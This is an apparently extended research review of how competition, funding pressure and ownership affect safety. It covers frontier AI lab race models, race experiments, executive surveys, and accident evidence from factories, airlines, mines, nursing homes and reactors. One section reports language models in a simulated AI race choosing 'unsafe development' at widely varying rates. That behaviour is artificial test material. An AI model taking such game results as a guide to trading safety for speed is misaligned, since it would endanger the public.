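*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race between AI labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

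| Labs | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximizes their joint profits. These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't estimates of what will happen, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would devote half their computing power to capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%.

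A lab in this model accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × w

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and w is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 7.5% and a w of one half, the sum is about 8.3%. Under the common rule it is only 0.25%, because nobody gains by beating the others and each decision takes the whole danger into account.

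The discount rate contributes only 0.75 points of the 8.3% threshold. If the labs were perfectly patient, the threshold would still be 7.5%, and Gan's other results imply a takeoff period of between 18 and 22 months. A higher discount rate has a clearer effect. At 15% a year, which investors in a young company might demand, the threshold would be about 11.3%, and the labs would put all the computing power they could into capability research and finish in 14.6 months. In this scenario, patient investors could keep the race from getting faster, but they couldn't bring it close to the common rule.

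One careful lab achieves little alone. If it adopts the common rule's research share, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from binding all three labs. UChicago Harris is more hopeful, reporting that a firm that convincingly commits to slowing down should lead its competitors to do the same. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. When one of two labs slows down a little, the other always does too, but with four labs the rivals speed up unless the prize is worth more than eight times what a lab would have without it.

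Giving more computing power to safety reduces risk less when labs are still racing. In Gan's model, when every lab must give 25% of its computing power to safety, racing labs take the extra from what they use to serve customers, and also raise capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It is 4% when labs give the same share to safety under a common rule. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to do little to slow labs, since it covers safety checks but leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

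Having fewer labs is safer in both versions of Gan's model, but the reason depends on how an exit affects the danger. In the version used for the table, five labs at a given research share are as dangerous in total as two, so five are more dangerous only because they race harder. In the other version, each lab carries its own fixed danger. By that version's formula, a lab would race no harder against four rivals than against one, but five labs would create two and a half times as much danger as two.

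Sharing research, like consolidation, can weaken the contest between labs. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and, in Gan's model, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases are delayed and omit some research, so they would have less effect.

### Models in which rivalry helps

All these models concern disasters that hurt every company. For ordinary errors, such as an airline's chatbot misstating the refund policy, competition can increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* considers one developer supplying a language model to several competing businesses. The harm from accidents falls on the businesses, mostly as lost reputation or fines, and either they or the developer can pay for extra safety training.

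A business that reduces its own accident costs can also take sales from its rivals. Suppose two businesses sell moderately similar products, and each has combined production and accident costs equal to 40% of the highest price any customer would pay. If safety training lowers one business's costs to 30% of that price, then in the model its profit before paying for the training rises by 49%, and its rival's profit falls by 11%. The business ignores its rival's loss when it decides how much to spend, so competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would be best for their combined profits. A merged owner would count that loss and would probably spend less.

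The developer, by contrast, may invest too little in safety, because its safety work benefits every customer but it has to bargain with each of them over fees and captures only part of the gain. A strict minimum standard would raise safety, but it could also reduce the developer's profits so much that it leaves the market.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that rivalry can make companies launch either too early or too late. In their model, two companies each have a technology that may be unsafe. They can launch it now, or test it privately and decide later. An early launch shows everyone whether the technology is safe and wins a larger share of the market, and a company can withdraw a product that proves dangerous. According to the paper, the model also fits self-driving cars, where companies rely on similar methods and are likely to have similar faults.

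If private testing is reliable, the companies learn nothing extra from launching early, but both may still do so for fear of losing the market. If testing is unreliable and the two technologies have the same faults, each company would rather let the other launch first and see what happens. Both may then wait even when launching would raise their joint profits. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the usual outcome changes from rushing to waiting for the other, and finally to neither launching early even if they coordinated.

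A merger would remove both distortions, so it could delay a launch or bring one forward. An earlier launch isn't necessarily good for the public. Choi and colleagues find that when an accident would do great harm to society, it is generally best if neither company launches early. Even a single owner times its launch correctly only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of its customers' gains to its profit. For example, if it pays for a quarter of the harm, its customers' gains would have to be three times its profit.

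Patience can also lead an owner to launch prematurely. Suppose an early launch loses $10 million on average in the first period but adds $15 million to profits in the second by increasing market share. An owner who values second-period profits at half their amount will wait, because the gain is worth only $7.5 million today. A more patient owner, who values those profits at nine tenths of their amount, will launch, because the gain is worth $13.5 million.

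### How the assumptions change the answer

| Model | Companies' resources | Who suffers the harm | Effect of fewer companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No budgets | Every team | Usually safer |
| Polborn | No budgets | Every company | One is safest; otherwise depends on who is left |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Fixed total for the industry | Every firm | Slower and safer |
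| Fudenberg and Koh | Development has no direct cost | Both firms | Not studied; always two |
| Gan | Each lab has its own, growing over time | Every lab | Slower and safer |
| *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* | Safety spending comes out of profits | The business that has the accident | Probably less safety spending |
| Choi and colleagues | No budgets | Partly the company, partly society | A joint owner may launch later or sooner |

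The case for consolidation is strongest when a disaster would hurt every company and being first brings a large prize. It is weak for everyday faults that a company's own customers notice and punish. Frontier labs face both risks, so a merger could reduce the risk of catastrophe but also make their chatbots less reliable.

The effect of consolidation also depends on what happens to the money. If two labs merge and keep both budgets, fewer companies share the same pool of money, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If a parent company closes a unit and spends the money elsewhere, the pool shrinks and the remaining companies have no more than before, which is closer to Gan's comparison. Neither model covers a merged lab that uses its combined computing power to go faster than either lab could alone.

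Most of the results on the number of companies treat the companies as alike, or nearly so. The labs in Gan's model have the same technology and computing power, so it makes no difference which one leaves. In Polborn's model, companies can differ in how much they want to win, and the outcome can get worse when a careful company leaves, even though fewer rivals remain.

None of these models includes a company that runs out of money or changes owners during the race. The closest case is a developer that leaves the market when regulation makes it unprofitable. Otherwise, the number of companies is fixed at the start, so the models cannot show whether impatient investors tend to close careful labs or reckless ones.

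## Race experiments and surveys of executives

Game theorists usually assume that companies work out which choice is best for them. The people running a company may not, so this section covers experiments on how people behave in a race and surveys of what managers admit to doing under pressure from investors.

### A race between pairs of players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player 1 step forward, and an unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points in the round itself, whatever the rival did:

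| Player's move | Points if the rival plays safe | Points if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

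These rules give players a strong incentive to play unsafe occasionally. If both players stay safe for all nine rounds, they tie and get 59 points each. A player who makes just one unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins outright and can expect about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both always play unsafe, each can expect 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 7 when it is 90%. So at the lowest risk level, both players score slightly more if they always play unsafe than if they always play safe, and nobody else is hurt.

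Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. From the second round on, they played unsafely 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. An evolutionary model of the game predicted a much sharper change, from almost entirely unsafe play at the two lower risk levels to almost entirely safe play at the highest.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, and those who had chosen riskier gambles in an earlier task didn't play unsafe more often. The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Players were less careful in it, but 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the researchers allowed for nationality and other factors, the differences between risk levels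 were no longer statistically significant.

### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis. The researchers looked for patterns after their planned tests had failed, and patterns found this way are more likely to be flukes. When both players had just played safe, players who were one step behind were more likely to play unsafe than players who were level, a difference equivalent to going from 50% to about 57%. If position made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 5% of the time. When the analysis excluded each player's first move, that figure was 11%.

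The pattern also depends on what the player did last. The paper's coefficients, added together, imply that players who had just played unsafe were somewhat more likely to do so again if they were ahead. In a simpler analysis that treats all situations alike, leaders played unsafe slightly more often overall. But players get ahead by playing unsafe, so the leaders probably include many people who would do so in any position. The real effect of falling behind might therefore be larger than the estimate. Researchers would have to give randomly chosen players a head start to find out. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk, and they warn against reading their results as cause and effect.

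Investors often leave a company because it is behind, and a careful pace would keep it behind. If falling behind does make people take risks, the company would be most tempted to take them just when it has the least money for testing, even if its managers were not unusually risk-seeking.

The payoffs could also explain this behavior. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up gained 1.4 points from every unsafe move and risked nothing, much like Shavell's company with few assets. The experiment can't show whether players who were behind chose unsafe moves because they hoped to catch up or because they had nothing to lose. It also can't show how a short runway affects players' choices, because no player could run out of money and the race was equally likely to end for both.

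The evidence that players copied each other is much stronger, although it is also exploratory. In the simpler analysis, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Impatient investors could therefore affect companies they don't own. A lab with patient funders might cut its testing because a rival with impatient funders had already cut theirs. Copying can also sustain caution, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as the other does.

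The stakes were tiny, and the players were mostly young adults who did not run companies. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test whether people would be more careful if an unsafe move could also injure strangers, or less careful if it harmed only strangers.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that both researchers also worked on, compared 420 records of seven language models playing the game with records from 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

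They also responded to risk very differently:

| Player | Unsafe play, 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, playing unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

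Players with similar averages could still play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of moves and positions. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The rival's last move was the best single predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but for GPT-5-nano the gap between the players was a far better predictor.

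The instructions partly shaped the models' behaviour. Describing a company's executive as risk-loving instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear whether models always understand the game. A separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race.

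The follow-up also included races with three to five players. Adding players changed the points on offer and the length of the instructions, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of having more rivals, and therefore about consolidation. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. When the instructions in these races did not describe the executive's attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When they described a risk-loving executive, it played unsafe more often when it was leading.

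These models are useful mainly as a warning that a simulated race can produce almost any level of caution, depending on the model and its instructions. I wouldn't use them as stand-ins for the managers of AI companies.

### What executives say they would cut

Surveys reach the people who make spending decisions, but they record what those people say, not what they do. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed US companies, and interviewed 20 more. Asked what their company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, about 80% agreed that it would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% agreed that it would delay a new project, even at a small cost in value. Only 8% said it would change its accounting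 assumptions.

| Companies | Would cut discretionary spending | Would delay a project |
|---|---|---|
| All listed companies | 80% | 55% |
| Profitable | 79% | 51% |
| Loss-making | 83% | 71% |
| Technology | 90% | 72% |
| Other industries | 79% | 53% |
| Private, for comparison | 86% | 59% |

The companies most like AI developers were thus among the most willing to delay projects. Stein's theory suggested that start-ups might be a partial exception, because investors learn little from their current earnings. The survey shows no sign that losses protected investment. This doesn't refute Stein, since the loss-making companies in the table were listed and most start-ups have no quarterly earnings target to miss. Private companies' answers don't suggest that staying off the stock market helps much, though only 46 replied.

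In a second question, which was closer to an experiment, Graham and colleagues described a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose funding cost 12%, so it was clearly worth doing. They varied only the earnings per share that the company would report this quarter if it went ahead. If the company would still hit the $1.90 that analysts expected, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If the project would lower earnings from $1.90 to $1.80, they put it at 59%. The project cost 10 cents a share in both cases, so the 21-point fall is good evidence that the target itself affects what managers say they would do. At technology companies, the average fell from 74% to 51%.

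This fits Stein's prediction that managers will refuse investments their shareholders would want. Many of the executives defended their choices as less harmful than missing a target, which could make investors suspect hidden problems and drive down the share price. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees thought every company would or should take steps like these to meet its earnings target, as long as the steps were legal and not too costly.

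Graham and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhojraj and Libby in which managers who were about to issue shares chose projects that they thought would raise short-term earnings over ones that would bring in more cash in total. An AI company that must soon raise money is in a similar position, although its investors may look at a new model's abilities instead of its earnings.

Only about 10% of the people invited to take the survey replied, and the companies were larger than average. Executives may also have repeated what they learned at business school. But few people would exaggerate their willingness to damage their own company, so the true figures could be higher.

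### Later surveys

In *Rising to the challenge of short-termism*, Barton, Bailey and Zoffer asked executives and directors around the world a nearly identical question in late 2015 and early 2016. Among respondents who said long-term thinking was a major part of their management's culture, 45% said their company would probably cut discretionary spending and 33% said it would probably delay a project. Among the other respondents, the figures were 71% and 55%.

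Combining the two groups gives about 62% and 47%, which are still large shares but lower than the 80% and 55% in the survey by Graham and colleagues, who collected most of their answers in November 2003. The gap between the groups is harder to interpret because the same people described both the culture and the likely cuts, and executives who like to see their company as far-sighted will probably give flattering answers to both questions. Barton and colleagues were also writing for a non-profit that campaigns for longer-term investment.

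The survey results suggest that short-term pressure doesn't come only from investors. Nearly 40% of respondents said the pressure they felt came from executives and boards. Among those who said the pressure was growing, 51% cited stronger competition in their industry as a reason, and 14% cited more vocal activist investors. If the same is true of AI, replacing an impatient investor with a patient one would leave much of the pressure in place.

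In a later survey that didn't depend on a missed target, Graham, Grennan and colleagues (2022, *Corporate culture*) questioned 1,348 North American executives. *Corporate Culture* (2020), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that 41% would choose the less valuable of two five-year projects because it favoured short-term profit. Yet many also believed their companies took too little risk. Managers who favour quick profits are not necessarily reckless, and some may be putting off bold projects as well as precautions.

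These questions about cuts and projects didn't mention safety. Maintenance comes closest, but the 2003 question grouped it with research and advertising, and a company could hit its target by cutting advertising without making anything more dangerous. The 2015–16 version gave only research and advertising as examples. FCLT Global (2014) reports a 2013 survey of 1,038 executives, who said short-term pressure affected decisions including "managing externalities", meaning a company's effects on outsiders. Those effects could be accidents, but they could equally be pollution or noise.

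## Money and safety in airlines, factories and nursing homes

Most of the executives Graham and colleagues surveyed said they would cut spending on things like maintenance to hit an earnings target. Accident records from older industries show whether people get hurt when companies run short of money, come under pressure from investors or change owners. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to rich or poor owners, so the best studies of these records look for events that changed a company's finances for reasons unrelated to safety.

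### When cash runs short

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US government injury records for 25,380 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for trends in each industry and state. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation, a typical gap between companies), its injury rate was 5.6% higher the next year, or about one more injury a year for every 430 workers. Injuries serious enough to cause a missed day of work rose by 6.5%. High debt preceded injuries but didn't follow them, which suggests that accidents weren't causing the debt.

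Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so it may only reflect other differences between richer and poorer companies. They therefore studied three events that left some companies with more or less cash than others.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
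|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less certain when the comparison stays within one industry |
| Credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt due in 2008 | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the freeze |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 workplaces, from 19 companies |

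The first two events changed cash flow by only about 30% of a standard deviation, so the actual changes in injuries were closer to 2% and 4%. Any one of these results could be a fluke, but the events affected different companies at different times, and a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern as cash in all three.

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. For an average airline of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which makes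 it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines have managers who are good at both profit and safety.

The link seems to come from the smaller airlines, where a one-point fall in margin went with 2% to 3% more accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose could not rule out chance as the reason for this difference, because accidents are rare. The result was clearer for reports of less serious hazards from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, a one-point fall in margin went with 4% to 8% more of these reports. At large airlines, higher profits went with more reported hazards, though a careful airline may also report more of what goes wrong. Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines too closely for them to cut back much on safety.

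Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, find that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, are more likely to recall products, and that their recalls are more frequent and more severe. They also use two events that cut cash flow across whole industries. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because someone first has to find the fault and admit it. If struggling companies are slower to do so, the link between financial trouble and unsafe products is stronger than the recalls suggest.

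A company short of cash may also lose some control to its funders. Loan agreements include covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt, and a borrower that breaches one has to negotiate with its lenders. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse after such a breach, and attributes this to cost cuts that lenders impose. Companies that breach covenants are usually in trouble already, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lenders' pressure from the effect of the trouble itself. A start-up that misses the condition for its next tranche of funding is in a similar position, because its investors gain bargaining power when it is least able to refuse them.

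### When business is booming

More money doesn't always make a workplace safer. When the price of copper rises, a mine has more cash for repairs, but every hour it stops work to make them costs more in lost sales. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used swings in world prices to study US metal mines and found that price rises substantially increased both injuries and breaches of safety rules. Events that gave a mine more cash without making its output more valuable reduced injuries.

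So both effects are real, and in these mines the cost of slowing down usually had the larger effect. A booming mine may also hire inexperienced workers, who could have more accidents even if managers don't neglect safety.

### Forecasts and shareholders

Investors can punish a company for narrowly missing its earnings forecast. eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed analysts' forecast by one penny per share, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) asked whether managers' efforts to avoid such misses harmed workers' safety. Using workplace records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator, they compared companies that met or just beat their forecast with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably.

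Companies that only just met the forecast had injury rates roughly 12% higher, according to ISHN's *Study* (2017), a trade magazine report. They had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Caskey and Ozel sorted companies by their results and could not see what managers intended, so a company might have pushed its staff hard for some other reason and met the forecast as a result.

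A similar pattern among airlines complicates Rose's finding. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target. The chance of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. One possible reason is that an airline just short of its target can still reach it by cutting costs, while one far below cannot. If so, the most dangerous time for an AI company could be the months before a funding milestone it might just reach, rather than when it has clearly failed.

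Listing on a stock market exposes a company to these pressures. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied US coal mines and found that safety deteriorated under listed owners, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most. The decline was concentrated where shareholders probably found it hardest to see what managers were doing, as Stein's theory would predict, and where the previous private owner had strong local ties. The reverse would have been a reasonable expectation, because listed companies have to disclose more and have more reputation to lose, as Gilje and Wittry pointed out in a 2021 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The study covers only coal mining, where the trade-off between speed and safety is unusually direct, so the result may not apply to every listing.

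Some shareholders seem to make companies safer. *Institutional investors and workplace safety* (Chung, Choi and Pham, 2025) found lower injury rates at US companies where institutions such as pension funds owned more of the shares. The link was strongest for "dedicated" investors (those who hold large stakes for a long time) based near the workplaces. This is the most direct evidence here that patient investors improve safety, but dedicated investors may simply prefer to buy safe companies.

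Chowdhury, Han and colleagues get around part of that problem in *Institutional shareholder distraction and workplace safety*. They looked for times when a company's big shareholders had reason to focus elsewhere because shares they owned in unrelated industries had risen or fallen sharply. Injuries were higher when shareholders were distracted. The shareholders and their patience had not changed, so attention appears to matter as well, and a patient investor who never asks about testing may do little for safety.

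### Opposite results after buyouts

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and a lot of borrowing, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplaces became safer after buyouts, although the evidence on debt might suggest the opposite. The study looked at workplaces belonging to listed US companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared each with up to five workplaces of similar size in the same industry that had never been through a buyout.

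Between the four years before the buyout and the four years after it, annual injuries per 100 workers fell by 0.74 to 1.00 more than in the comparison group, a drop of 11% to 15%. The improvement began in the second year, about when new working methods might start to have an effect, and lasted at least until the fourth. OSHA inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer problems, which suggests that companies weren't just recording fewer injuries. The share of inspections with a serious violation fell from 33% before a buyout to between 23% and 26% afterwards, adjusted for changes elsewhere.

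The new owners cut about 13% of jobs at the average workplace, but mostly at sites that were already fairly safe, so cutting dangerous jobs doesn't explain the fall in injuries. Debt still seemed to do harm, since injuries fell less after buyouts with more borrowing, but something else must have outweighed it. Executives told the researchers that their new owners collected far more data on daily operations and sold off distracting side businesses. A former executive of one private equity firm said that it sometimes planned for earnings to fall for two years while it invested, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Injuries fell most at companies that, before the buyout, had many analysts following them and many fast-trading shareholders.

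The study's main weakness is that private equity firms choose which companies to buy, and they may pick ones with obvious waste and disorder, whose safety is easy to improve. The study also covers only workplaces that the government surveyed both before and after the buyout, which leaves out any that the new owners closed.

In nursing homes, private equity had a much worse effect. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Between 2000 and 2017, private equity firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes. After a buyout, homes took in healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care. The study therefore used the distance between patients and homes. Patients tend to choose the closest home, so those living near one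 owned by private equity are more likely to go there, whatever their state of health.

By this method, going to a home owned by private equity raised a patient's chance of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by 11%. A simpler comparison, which doesn't fully correct for the healthier patients at these homes, showed an increase of only 2%. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, an earlier version of the study, estimated the increase at 10%, which implied 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

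Changes inside the homes help explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and interest payments more than tripled. The homes did add registered nurses, whose work is more medical, and the sickest patients seem to have received care as good as before. Most of the extra deaths were among lower-risk patients, who may depend more on the assistants.

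Private equity firms choose their nursing homes too, and Gupta and colleagues could only partly correct for this. Not every study agrees with theirs. They cite one by Huang and Bowblis of five chains in Ohio, which found little evidence of worse care but did not look at deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that staffing improved after buyouts where homes faced strong competition and worsened where they faced little. This suggests that consolidation may lower quality, at least the kind that customers can compare.

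### Who gets hurt, who can tell, and who pays

Part of the contrast may come from the previous owners. Buyouts freed the listed companies in the first study from quarterly forecasts, whereas Gupta and colleagues describe private equity as bringing a stronger short-term profit motive than independent private owners have. The same kind of fund could thus be more patient than stock market investors but less patient than family owners. Consistent with this, Cohn and colleagues found no fall in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private, although that sample was small.

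The rest probably comes from each industry's incentives, as a third case helps to show. Starting in the late 1990s, US utilities that charged regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not and found that safety had, if anything, improved, although many people had feared that the buyers would cut corners. Fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all declined, even though the reactors were producing more electricity. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

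| | Workplaces after buyouts | Nursing homes | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Workers, and the owner through lost work and higher costs | Mostly patients | The owner through shutdowns; the public in a disaster |
| Who can see quality | Workers and inspectors | Patients and families, but poorly | Inspectors |
| Who pays | Mostly customers | Mostly the government | Buyers of electricity |
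| Safety after the sale | Better | Worse | No worse, perhaps better |

A factory injury stops work, raises insurance premiums and makes hiring harder. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the company about $99,000 in total, a rough figure that rests on many assumptions. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down after a fault, and running reactors were extremely profitable in the competitive market. Hausman thinks this is why the new owners improved maintenance. The utilities had less reason to do so, because regulators let them pass their costs on to customers.

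A nursing home that gives worse care loses little business. Many of its patients are frail or confused and choose it because it is close, and earlier research found that published quality ratings hardly affected demand. The government supplies about 75% of the average home's revenue. Gupta and colleagues found that the decline in quality came from homes that relied more than most on Medicare, which supports this explanation. But the three industries differ in many other ways, and no study has changed one of these conditions while holding the rest constant.

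### What should carry over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that a shortage of cash hurts safety. Studies of factories, airlines and product recalls have all found this, using different methods and in different decades. Cohn and Wardlaw attribute it to the slow, uncertain benefits of safety work, and the benefits of testing an AI model are at least as slow and uncertain as those of installing guard rails. The effect should be strongest at start-ups. The richest labs are more like the large airlines in Rose's study, where profits had no clear effect on safety, except that those airlines also had a strict regulator.

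For the richest labs, the metal mines are probably a better guide. Extra cash improved safety in the mines only when it came without a boom. Investors tend to offer a lab money when demand for its models is rising fast, which is also when each week of delay costs it the most. A large funding round might therefore do little to improve testing, even if the investors are patient.

The results on changes of owner suggest asking, for each danger, whether the people harmed can take their money elsewhere, though they don't show whether sales and mergers are good or bad for safety in general. Business customers soon notice a model that gets facts wrong and can switch to another, so a new owner who wants to sell the company at a profit has a reason to fix it. But if a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the victims never chose the product and don't pay for it, so they have even less influence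 over the developer than nursing home patients have over the home.

These effects are unlikely to be the same size in AI development. An 11% drop in cuts, sprains and falls gives little idea of how the risk of a disaster would change, because different precautions prevent each. Cohn and colleagues describe the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. Under intense pressure to cut costs, managers had removed a replacement pressure valve from the draft budget in each of the two previous years, and investigators concluded that the old valve's failure contributed to the accident. Injury statistics from those two years would not have shown the effect of delaying the replacement.

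Rare harms are also very hard to study in this way. Researchers would need records of about 3,500 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group of companies is 10% more dangerous than another of the same size. Rose had fewer than 1,000, of which about 120 were fatal. Even detecting a doubling of the danger would take about 70 accidents, which is too many to wait for if the accidents are AI catastrophes.

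Hausman faced the same difficulty. No one can directly measure the risk of a meltdown from a few decades of American data, so she assumed that it rises and falls with fires and other small events. She also stressed that the good results depended on a regulator with the power to shut a reactor down, and no regulator yet watches frontier labs that closely. Finally, she cautioned that owners of reactors close to permanent closure have few future profits to protect and may skip repairs. The same could be true of a parent company considering selling or closing its self-driving unit.

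## Uber's self-driving unit, 2015 to 2020

Uber's new chief executive considered closing the company's self-driving unit in the months before one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. This makes the unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), a good case for studying whether an impatient owner harms safety. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's data, company records and interviews, but has no section on ATG's finances. Most of what outsiders know about the pressure on ATG comes from employees who spoke to journalists anonymously.

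### Behind its rivals and at risk of closure

Uber founded its self-driving unit, ATG, in 2015. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, called self-driving cars "existential" for the company, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). Carrier Management (2019) reports that Uber spent $230 million on self-driving research in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, amounts that include some other projects, such as flying cars.

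Dara Khosrowshahi took over from Kalanick in August 2017. ATG was losing $100 million to $200 million a quarter, according to a New York Times report carried in ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona*. Uber planned to list its shares by the end of 2019 and had to convince investors that it could eventually make a profit. Khosrowshahi was already getting rid of loss-making businesses and considered closing ATG too.

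ATG aimed to win approval by the end of 2018 to start testing a self-driving taxi service in Arizona, but its cars were far from ready. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that ATG was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions by the safety driver, the person in a test car who takes over when the system fails. Waymo's cars had averaged nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California the year before. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but these differences can hardly explain a 400-fold gap.
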